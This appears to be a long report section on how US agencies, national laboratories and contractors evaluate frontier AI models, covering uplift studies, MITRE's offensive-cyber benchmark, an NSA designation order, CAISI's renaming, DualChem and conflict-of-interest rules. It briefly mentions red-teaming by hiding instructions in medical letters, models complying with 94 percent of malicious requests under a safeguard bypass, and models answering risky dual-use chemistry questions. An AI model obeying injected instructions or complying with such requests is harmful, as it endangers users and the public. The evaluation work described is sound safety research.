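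OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint biology evaluation in July 2024. Most earlier tests had used written questions, which don't measure whether someone can carry out an experiment. The partners planned to watch experts and novices perform standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells and separating them, with help from GPT-4o. The model could see what they were doing and talk to them.

The aim was to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. OpenAI had tried a written version earlier that year with 50 biology experts and 50 students, randomly assigning them to use either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a group of 50 split in two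 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

The Los Alamos announcement described the design but not the number of participants or any results, and no results appear to have been published since. If the partners found that the model helped novices, they would have good reason to withhold which tasks became easier. But they could still publish the number of participants and the average difference, as OpenAI did for the written study.

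The laboratories also use AI companies' models for their own research. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The Genesis Mission then made AI for science a national program. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the mission, the Secretary of Energy is to work with private companies to build scientific models using the laboratories' computers and data. A laboratory that depends on a company's model for its research may find it awkward to report that the model is dangerous. The FFRDC rules don't directly address this problem, because the laboratory is the company's customer rather than its competitor.

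### Oak Ridge's security center

Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023. Its first subjects were cybersecurity, biometrics, the analysis of maps and satellite images, and nuclear nonproliferation. Its partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security.

Unlike the NNSA, the center mostly studies how an adversary could attack an AI system, for example by tampering with its training data, and what would happen to an agency that relied on it. An inspector who uses AI to search satellite images for undeclared nuclear sites needs to know about these risks even if the AI couldn't help anyone build a bomb.

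When Oak Ridge announced the center, it described a research program but reported no test results. The center's work for security agencies would normally stay within those agencies, so the public record covers its purpose much more than its findings.

### MITRE's OCCULT

MITRE's cyber evaluation is the most open of these cases. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis et al., 2025) examines whether language models can help with offensive cyber operations (attacks on computer networks). Many earlier tests used puzzles from hacking competitions, which a model either solves or doesn't. MITRE wanted to know which parts of a realistic attack a model could do, and how well.

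The researchers built three trial benchmarks:

- a multiple-choice test of how real attackers work;
- an exercise in which the model examines data about an organization's network for weaknesses, a job that specialized software already does;
- a simulation in which the model acts as the attacker and chooses each move itself.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, answered more than 90 percent of the hard multiple-choice questions correctly, the first model the researchers had seen do this. In the simulation, newer models from Meta and Mistral did much better than earlier ones.

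The multiple-choice result shows that the model knew a great deal about hacking, but picking the right move from a list is easier than making it on a live network, where a mistake may alert the defenders. The simulation is better evidence of what a model could do, though its realism depends on MITRE's simulator. MITRE published its method and overall findings, which the nuclear testers could not do, but outsiders can't easily repeat the simulation because MITRE owns the software.

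These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By mid-2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OCCULT is still useful for its design, because testers can give newer models the same kinds of task.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

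Until 2026, the Commerce Department led the testing of frontier models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put Commerce's testing center, then called CAISI, in charge of evaluating them for national security risks, with help from agencies with relevant expertise. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved the main decision away from Commerce.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified US networks, decides which models qualify. The director must consult the National Cyber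 Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but doesn't need their agreement.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help the government choose those partners. The public may not get the model until after this early release.

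Only cyber capabilities count toward the designation, so a model that was unusually helpful with biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it. The Energy Department, which has the nuclear expertise, isn't among the agencies that the order names to design the system, although those agencies may coordinate with others.

In a memorandum issued three days later, the president also directed the Secretary of Energy, along with defense and intelligence officials, to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include joint testing and research. The memorandum gives the laboratories a mandate to work with developers but no say in which models are covered.

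NIST also has only a consulting role. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has rare expertise because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. For the same reason, it may want early access to a powerful model for its own operations. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part.

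### Whether the system is voluntary

The order expressly bars using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or clearance for new models. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless argues that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight. A company can refuse to hand over a model early but can't stop the agency from benchmarking the model once it is on sale. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

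"Licensing" is too strong a word for the framework as written, since a developer could ignore it without breaking any of its rules. The suspension of Anthropic's model makes the label more plausible in practice, because a company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw a model has good reason to volunteer, particularly if it also sells to federal agencies.

The opposite worry is that the framework covers too little. The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers might decline to join, officials might define covered models narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money and left unclear which organizations would do the technical work of building the benchmark.

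Outsiders can't settle these questions because the White House chose not to release the framework. It announced in early August that it had met the deadline. According to The Next Web, the benchmark and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself isn't. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the list of trusted partners was also undisclosed and that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing.

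The administration still hadn't published the framework in the fall, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner noted in October that outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with other governments, a restriction that would affect foreign testers such as Britain's.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. A published threshold would let a developer tune a model to score just below it, and published questions could reveal the NSA's methods. The harm in publishing who takes part, how long reviews last, or how a company can dispute a designation is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to trust institutions about AI's high-stakes outputs without verifiable evidence, an objection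 that also applies to a secret review of the models.

### The "super intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, so "super intelligence" in a federal document covers an ordinary chatbot as well as the most advanced model.

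The order had little immediate effect on the laboratories. Existing contracts, grants and regulations keep their wording, and the new name doesn't change the work that task orders require. New solicitations and reports will probably use the new term, which could cause some confusion because industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs still refer to AI.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence to Congress and to consider whether it should replace the current definition of AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wiley expects that the resulting amendments could affect the laws that authorize NIST's standards work and the Energy Department's research. The current definition applies until Congress changes it, but a narrower one might exclude some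 systems that the laboratories now study from those programs.

In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's job is to coordinate the government's work on AI, but under the June 2 order the director of the NSA is still responsible for designating models.

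| Who | Role in testing frontier models |
|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered, on cyber capabilities alone |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Lead the design of the benchmark and the voluntary framework |
| National Cyber Director and science adviser | Advise on designations and help to manage CAISSI |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates AI policy across the government |
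| CAISSI | Evaluates models and has a part in the framework |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Test for nuclear risks and may test jointly with industry |
| Developers | Choose whether to give early access |

### CAISSI's three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it at NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That November it joined several other agencies in setting up a task force on national security risks, and the Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories.

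The institute published some of its results. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 percent of 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The difference is only four challenges and could easily be due to chance.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. The center continued testing, and that September it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, these models complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the order of September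 2026.

The center's leadership has changed several times. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. At the costs per researcher of MITRE's two AI centers, that would pay for roughly 12 to 26 researchers. They would have to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, write technical guidance and help other agencies test the AI they buy. The center tests OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

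The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems were performing. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, and no public explanation has emerged.

The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is fair as far as publication goes. A buyer can look up a car's crash-test results, but an agency choosing a model in late 2026 has no recent federal safety report unless CAISI shares one privately.

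### The draft on measuring uplift

CAISSI hasn't stopped publishing entirely. On November 24, 2026, about two weeks after the Associated Press story, it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. Anyone can comment until February 22. Under its previous name, the center had earlier issued a draft on automated tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

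Guidance on uplift is valuable because these studies are hard to do well. Suppose evaluators give one group of novices a model and the internet, and another group only the internet. They then count how many people in each group complete a harmless task that calls for similar skills to a dangerous one. Let p₁ be the share who succeed without the model and p₂ the share who succeed with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about n people:

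n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 40 percent | 29 |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 196 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 432 |

A small study can detect a very large effect, but it would probably not detect that a model doubles the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, even though doubling the number of people who could carry out a dangerous task would be serious. If each participant cost $5,000 in pay, materials and supervision, the study with 196 people in each group would cost about $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

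Shared methods would help laboratories and companies compare their findings and avoid studies too small to be informative. But the draft covers how to test models, so it doesn't replace the reports that stopped, which described how particular models had performed. An agency could follow all of the guidance and still not know whether CAISI had found a problem in the model it was about to buy.

### The move toward the White House

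In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISSI jointly. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

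Critics fear the center will lose its independence. White House staff could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed a company the president favored, or have a rival's model tested more harshly. CAISI was never fully independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can fire. But NIST has long been known for technical work that both parties accept, and its scientists are further from daily politics than the president's advisers are.

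Others think the move could give CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. This argument has some merit. The White House might overlook even an excellent report from a small office inside NIST, but the NSA director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among others, before designating a model, so a finding that reaches them could affect the decision.

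The timing of the publication halt doesn't settle the argument. Congress noticed the halt before the planned transfer became public, so the transfer can't have caused it. But the two White House officials had been invited to help run the center about four months earlier, and nobody has disclosed who decided to stop publishing.

CAISSI could gain influence while losing independence, since advisers who trust the center may listen to it more but keep its findings to themselves. For now, the loss is easier to document, because the safety reports have stopped and the larger budget is still only hoped for. The administration could answer much of the criticism by letting CAISSI publish a short, unclassified summary of each evaluation, whatever the results.

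## What commercial contractors do and how their conflicts of interest are handled

CAISI cannot afford to build every test it needs, and its newest chemistry benchmark came from Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data and AI software. Larger contractors, such as Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, SAIC and Accenture Federal Services, supply agencies with engineers and consultants for more routine work.

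### What agencies buy

The benefits agency with the AI assistant could hire companies for five kinds of work:

- building test software that reruns the assistant on old claims after every update;
- red teaming, such as hiding instructions in medical letters;
- staffing the agency's AI office, where contractors may keep the list of AI systems and help to prepare purchases;
- writing governance documents, including the policy on when an examiner must read the original letter;
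- monitoring the assistant in use and warning the agency when errors increase.

Award records rarely separate AI assurance from general technology services. In May 2020 the General Services Administration gave Booz Allen a five-year task order worth up to $800 million to develop AI for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of CDAO. The work included labeling data and moving finished products into military programs. In February 2022 the center chose 79 vendors for agreements specifically on testing and evaluating AI, with a combined ceiling of $249 million. Both amounts are limits on what agencies may order, so neither shows how much testing took place.

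A smaller award is better documented because a losing bidder challenged it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes maps and satellite images, chose Deloitte to design, build and run a center for automating its office work over five years. Deloitte's price was $16,249,595, according to GAO's *Steel Point Solutions, LLC* (2021). Deloitte was already helping the agency decide which technology to buy and reviewing the security of its systems, so it could be advising the agency on Deloitte's own software and reviewing that software's security.

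### DualChem

DualChem, which Scale released on October 28, 2026, tests how language models handle chemistry questions whose answers could help either an honest researcher or someone who wants to do harm. Scale built it with CAISSI under a cooperative research and development agreement signed in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

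Government specialists helped set the scope and question categories. Chemistry experts then wrote 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that a question might ask how to synthesize a protein, since the same process can produce a good or a bad material. Scale withheld the data so that models couldn't train on the questions.

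Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. On average, the models answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the best models are clearly better than average, but a two-point difference between models could be due to chance.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry also took part, and that their accuracy rose from about 32 percent to about 48 percent with a model's help. The average model scored close to that alone, so the participants may have gained mostly by passing on the model's answers. The benefit to someone who has never studied chemistry could be larger or smaller.

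Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Answering is sometimes reasonable, because the questions are ambiguous by design and a model that refused them all would be useless to a chemistry student. But Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and she found no such pattern. The models' ratings of each question's seriousness also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

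Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recalls that scientists ask of any experiment what it measured and what claims that supports. DualChem measured answers to written questions. The results support the claims that models can provide a good deal of chemistry knowledge relevant to misuse and that their refusals don't reliably match the risk. They don't show whether someone could obtain the ingredients, carry out the reaction and survive it. No one can convert a gain of 16 percentage points on a written test into a probability of an attack.

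Biology studies have produced very different results on computer-based and laboratory tasks. In Scale's *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. But when 153 novices attempted laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2 percent of those with a model completed it, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. If the groups were equal in size, about four people with a model and five without one succeeded. The trial was therefore far too small to rule out that a model doubles the success rate.

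The laboratory result may also be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice. Newer models gave better advice. A chemistry trial of the same kind would give better evidence about danger than another 600 questions, but it would cost much more and raise its own safety problems.

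Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks were no longer informative, though some hard ones still were. The top score on DualChem is 67 percent, which leaves room to measure further improvement.

Scale has a commercial interest in this field. It sells software to national security agencies and data to AI developers, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any domain the government cares about. CAISI would have good reason to retest a few of the models itself, though none of this shows that the scores are wrong.

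### The Pentagon's medical red-teaming exercise

In the fall of 2024, CDAO brought in Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, to run a red-teaming exercise on two possible uses of language models in military medicine: summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health records systems also took part, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025).

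More than 200 clinicians and health care analysts volunteered to compare three popular models without knowing which was which. They acted out realistic situations, such as summarizing a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, using fictional cases so that no real patient's data was at risk.

The department announced in January 2025 that participants had reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics. A spokesperson declined to name the models or give much detail about the problems, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025).

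The 200 participants reported 800 findings, about four each, which mostly shows that clinicians can find problems quickly when asked to look. The total can't be treated as an error rate because the department didn't say how many conversations the participants had, how many findings were duplicates or how many could have hurt a patient. A military hospital also can't use the results to choose a model, since it doesn't know which one did worst.

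The exercise was more useful for collecting test cases. CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department to run similar exercises. The need for such tests soon became more pressing. In late 2025 the Defense Health Agency released, on a limited basis, a tool that records and analyzes conversations with patients, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), which links to the agency's later news.

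### Three kinds of conflict

Federal contracting law recognizes three kinds of organizational conflict of interest. GAO first set them out in a 1995 decision about health plans, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) proposes adding their definitions to the regulation.

- **Unequal access to information.** A company has information from the government that other bidders lack and that could help it win. For example, a company that monitors an agency's chatbot knows which questions it gets wrong, and then bids to replace it.
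- **Biased ground rules.** A company helps to write the requirements for a contract it may later bid on. A consultant drafting an agency's AI policy could require a type of audit log that only its own product keeps.
- **Impaired objectivity.** A company has a financial or other reason to give the government less than impartial advice. A company that tests a chatbot sold by itself or a competitor is the obvious case.

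The proposed rule would not treat experience alone as a conflict of interest. A company that has tested ten chatbots for an agency will probably write a better bid for the eleventh, but the rule would consider this a natural advantage. Contracting officers would also need hard facts, rather than suspicion, to find a conflict.

The simplest way for an agency to handle a conflict of interest is to avoid it. The agency can disqualify a bidder, ask more than one company for advice, or write the job so that it requires no subjective judgment. It can also let a company do the job but exclude it from related work until a fixed date or event. FFRDCs face a stricter rule, since their sponsoring agreements bar them from competing for nearly all other federal work.

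Mitigation lets a company keep the work under conditions written into its contract. The best-known measure is a firewall, which keeps staff on one project from sharing information with staff on another. Disclosure supports the other remedies. The proposed rule would require bidders to report possible conflicts when they submit proposals, and contractors to report new ones as they arise. The agency can also accept the risk of impaired objectivity if the company's work is worth it, or a senior official can waive the conflict rules.

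The proposed rule exempts purchases of commercial products, so an agency that buys off-the-shelf AI testing software might never ask whether the software's maker also sells the models being tested. DualChem also falls outside these rules, because a cooperative research and development agreement isn't a purchase.

### A company that tests what it sells

Suppose the vendor of the benefits agency's assistant is paid $6 million a year for it and bids $400,000 to test it. At a 10 percent margin, the vendor would earn a $40,000 profit from the test. If the assistant fails the test, the vendor could lose $30 million in sales over five years.

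The vendor can improve its chances through lenient grading, without falsifying anything. Suppose the assistant misstates a deciding fact in 1.5 percent of claims, above the agency's limit of 1 percent. Under strict grading, it has about a 1 percent chance of getting through 299 claims without an error. But graders have to decide whether "the patient can rarely stand" is an acceptable summary of "the patient cannot stand for more than ten minutes". If the vendor's graders excuse two out of three errors as matters of wording, the measured error rate falls to 0.5 percent and the assistant's chance of passing rises to about 22 percent.

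The same discretion can hurt a competitor. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.2 percent passes 55 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the time if graders also count one harmless wording difference as an error for every real error.

| Remedy | How the agency could apply it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Hire a company that sells no competing assistant | Fewer bidders and perhaps a higher price |
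| Less subjective work | Supply the claims, the correct answers and the grading rules itself | The agency needs experts to write them |
| Firewall | Keep the testers apart from the sales staff | The company still profits from a pass |
| Disclosure | Require the vendor to list its products and customers | Nothing changes unless the agency acts on the list |
| Exclusion from later work | Let the company test, but bar it from selling the agency an assistant for three years | Doesn't help if it has already sold one |
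| Waiver | Let the vendor test its own product | The whole conflict |

A firewall prevents unequal access to information much better than it prevents impaired objectivity. It can stop a tester from passing a competitor's results to the sales team, but the testers still work for the same company and may favor its interests.

Spot checks can also easily miss a small number of errors. If the vendor's graders excused three errors among the 299 claims, an examiner who regraded 60 claims at random would have only a 49 percent chance of finding any of them. To raise that to 95 percent, the examiner would have to regrade nearly 190. For a job this small, the agency might as well have its own examiners do all the grading. The vendor could still supply the software that runs the test, as long as the agency chooses the claims.

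### What happens when a competitor complains

NGA's contract with Deloitte is close to this example. Deloitte would recommend, supply and maintain automation software under the new contract. Under one existing task order, it helped the agency decide which technology to invest in. Under another contract, it carried out security assessments and helped manage the approvals that software needs before it can run on the agency's systems.

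The contracting officer investigated the conflicts only after the losing bidder, Steel Point Solutions, protested to GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts. Deloitte's proposal had included only the sample mitigation plan from the agency's bidding documents. For the investment advice, the officer relied on a promised firewall, but there was no evidence that anyone had put one in place. For the security reviews, the officer relied on a 2018 proposal in which Deloitte had offered to stay out of evaluating its own work. Deloitte had also said in that proposal that it wouldn't pursue contracts that created this kind of conflict.

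GAO ruled for Steel Point in July 2021, calling the investment advice a textbook example of a company in a position to influence its own well-being. It dismissed the concern about a third Deloitte contract, for human resources, as too remote. The contracting agency then waived the conflict. Steel Point protested again, arguing that Deloitte had to neutralize the conflict before the agency could waive it. GAO rejected that argument because an agency wouldn't need a waiver if the conflict were already gone, according to PubK, a legal news service.

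According to Fox Rothschild (2025), GAO usually defers to an agency that has seriously considered a conflict, but competitors have recently won some protests. A January 2026 ruling was the third in about six months to uphold a protest over impaired objectivity, according to Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026). It concerned an $18.2 million Air Force task order issued to DDC IT in June 2025. As at NGA, the contracting officer decided to conduct a formal investigation only after a competitor protested, according to GAO.

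Agencies can still use a contractor that has a conflict of interest by mitigating or waiving the conflict. In a case brought by Lockheed Martin, GAO accepted that the agency's later review of a contractor's work was enough to mitigate the conflict, according to PubK's *Protester Claimed Another Offeror Had an Impaired Objectivity OCI*. In July 2026, GAO dismissed a conflict claim over a technology support order from the Bureau of Indian Affairs because the bureau had waived the conflict, according to GAO's *Goldbelt Nighthawk, LLC* (2026). OrangeSlices AI's *Protest Decision Posted* (2026) puts the order at $37 million.

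This system protects competitors better than it protects the people who rely on a test. A losing bidder can protest, but a veteran who got a wrong answer from a badly tested chatbot can't. If only one company bids, probably nobody will complain. Even a successful protest may only lead the agency to document the conflict properly before going ahead with the contract.

Stronger conflict-of-interest rules are overdue. In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring them within 18 months, but officials didn't propose them until January 2025. Officials had proposed an earlier set in 2011 and withdrew it ten years later. According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Part 3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), where the new rules were supposed to go, left them out, though officials plan to issue a policy later.

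In 2026, Senator Ernst's office published a letter complaining that the rules were still unfinished nearly two years after the deadline. That June, officials began formal rulemaking on the wider rewrite with the first four of 12 planned proposals, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Until the new conflict rules arrive, contracting officers must rely on older text and GAO's decisions, which don't mention most of the problems specific to AI testing.

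### The case for using contractors

Contractors can often assemble a team faster than an agency can hire one. A company that can find chemists, write 600 questions and run 30 models adds a lot of capacity to an office as small as CAISI. Companies with many customers may also have seen a fault elsewhere before it appears in an agency's system.

Contractors are less reliably fast when the method is new. DualChem came out 20 months after Scale and the government signed their agreement, long enough for developers to replace their models several times. The medical exercise produced results only a few months after the participants began, but those results were a list of problems instead of a measurement.

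Competition can save money and gives agencies a choice of methods. Ten companies submitted proposals in the second phase of the Air Force competition. NGA judged Steel Point's technical proposal superior but chose Deloitte for its past performance and its price, which was 45 percent below Steel Point's $29.6 million. Accepting a weaker technical proposal to save money may be riskier for testing than for office software, because a cheaper testing bid can mean fewer test cases, and an agency without its own experts may not notice.

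The main argument against using contractors is that the companies that know most about AI often sell it, or hope to. An agency may also become dependent on a contractor that staffs its AI office, writes its policy and owns its test software. Replacing the contractor would mean losing the people who know how the tests work, so the agency has less incentive to question the test results.

Government-run testing on hidden data, which NIST (2026) offers to developers who volunteer their models, avoids some of these problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that CDAO go beyond vendor-led benchmarking pilots and set up a formal program with a shared store of benchmarks. Contractors could still write questions and build software for programs like these, but it is important that the agency keep the test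 data and decide what counts as a pass.

### Reviews of consulting contracts

In February 2025 the General Services Administration asked agencies to review their consulting contracts with the ten highest-paid firms and justify the ones they wanted to keep. The list included Booz Allen, Leidos, SAIC, Accenture Federal Services and Deloitte. The administration said the firms were due to receive more than $65 billion in fees in 2025 and later years.

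In April 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the end of a group of contracts worth $5.1 billion, including consulting work by Accenture, Deloitte and Booz Allen that he said civilian employees could do. In May he told the department to justify new technology consulting contracts by showing that neither its own staff nor the direct provider of the service could do the work. Separately from the cost reviews, the Treasury Department canceled all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen, worth $21 million in total, in January 2026 because a former Booz Allen employee had leaked tax records.

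None of these announcements separated AI assurance from other consulting, so the effect on testing is hard to measure. The clearest loss was at DOT&E, where Hegseth's separate order in May 2025 ended contractor support. Elsewhere, assurance work was probably more vulnerable to cuts than software development, which gives agencies products that people use, because an agency may not notice the loss of a risk review until something goes wrong.

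It was reasonable to look closely at this spending, because a contractor paid by the hour to write AI policies has little reason to finish. But the May rule is poorly suited to testing. Buying a software license directly from the provider can save money by removing a middleman. Buying an AI system directly means buying it from the vendor, and the consultant who is removed may have been the only person checking the vendor's claims.

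## Hiring, security clearances and pay

An agency that commissions an assessment pays mostly for people's time, so the work depends heavily on whom the assessor can hire. For classified work, a tester needs a security clearance, a government decision that a person may see classified information. Getting one often takes more than six months, which affects who applies, what new staff do at first and how managers plan their teams.

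### What employers are looking for

In August 2026 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was advertising for an AI assurance engineer. The engineer would write test plans, decide what counts as success, test generative models and AI agents for defense and health care, and report the results to government sponsors. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree in a technical field, experience with Python, and some knowledge of AI and of test and evaluation. The laboratory set no minimum years of experience. It preferred applicants with a master's degree and experience with benchmarks or adversarial testing.

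Statistics is one of the degrees the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory accepts for its *AI Assurance Subject Matter Expert* job, so a test statistician who can program has a realistic chance. For the senior position, the laboratory prefers at least ten years in test and evaluation or a doctorate. People who want to test drones and other autonomous systems could look for jobs like the laboratory's *Autonomy Test and Evaluation Engineer* (2025), which paid between $90,000 and $230,000.

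Machine-learning engineers usually need more education. For a position listed on a job board on June 3, 2026, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2026) wanted a master's degree or doctorate and at least four years of experience designing and building AI algorithms. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI/ML Engineering* requires a master's degree, or a bachelor's degree and two years of relevant experience. Lincoln accepts degrees in statistics, systems engineering and even mechanical engineering.

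Security testers have the clearest route from the AI industry into these jobs. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's posting for a *Senior Artificial Intelligence Researcher* lists red teaming, attacks on AI agents and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as people want) as relevant research, and also lists experience at frontier AI organizations. MITRE hires AI security engineers without a clearance, but most of its other AI security jobs in the table below require a high-level clearance from the first day. MITRE's postings are undated.

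| Job | Clearance on the first day | Clearance later | Workplace | Posted salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assurance engineer, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Interim Secret | Top Secret | Laurel, Maryland | $100,000 to $245,000 |
| AI security engineer, MITRE | None | Top Secret/SCI with polygraph, within a year | Onsite | $121,600 to $182,400 |
| Senior scientist, biology and AI, MITRE | Top Secret/SCI | The same | Onsite | $119,500 to $179,500 |
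| Senior adversarial AI engineer, MITRE | Top Secret/SCI with polygraph | The same | Hybrid | $143,600 to $215,400 |
| Cyber intelligence AI engineer, MITRE | Top Secret/SCI with polygraph | The same | Onsite | $174,000 to $261,000 |

SCI stands for sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods and requires a separate approval. A polygraph is a lie-detector test.

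A clearance doesn't guarantee better pay. MITRE's senior scientist role requires a Top Secret/SCI clearance at hire, but its salary range is slightly lower than that of the AI security engineer role, which doesn't require any clearance at hire. Specialty and seniority seem to affect pay more.

Some of the skills that assurance requires rarely appear in titles like these. The laboratory where MITRE watches people work with AI needs human-factors researchers, who study how people use machines. Policy analysts are needed to write the rule for when a benefits examiner must read the original medical letter. People with these backgrounds should search by skill and by agency, since a job that involves AI may not have "AI" in its title. So should systems engineers, who make sure that the parts of a system work together. Their jobs can have similar conditions to the AI jobs above. For instance, Johns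 Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Senior Electro-Optical Systems Engineer* requires an interim Secret clearance to start and eventually Top Secret/SCI, and doesn't allow telework.

### Secret, Top Secret, L and Q

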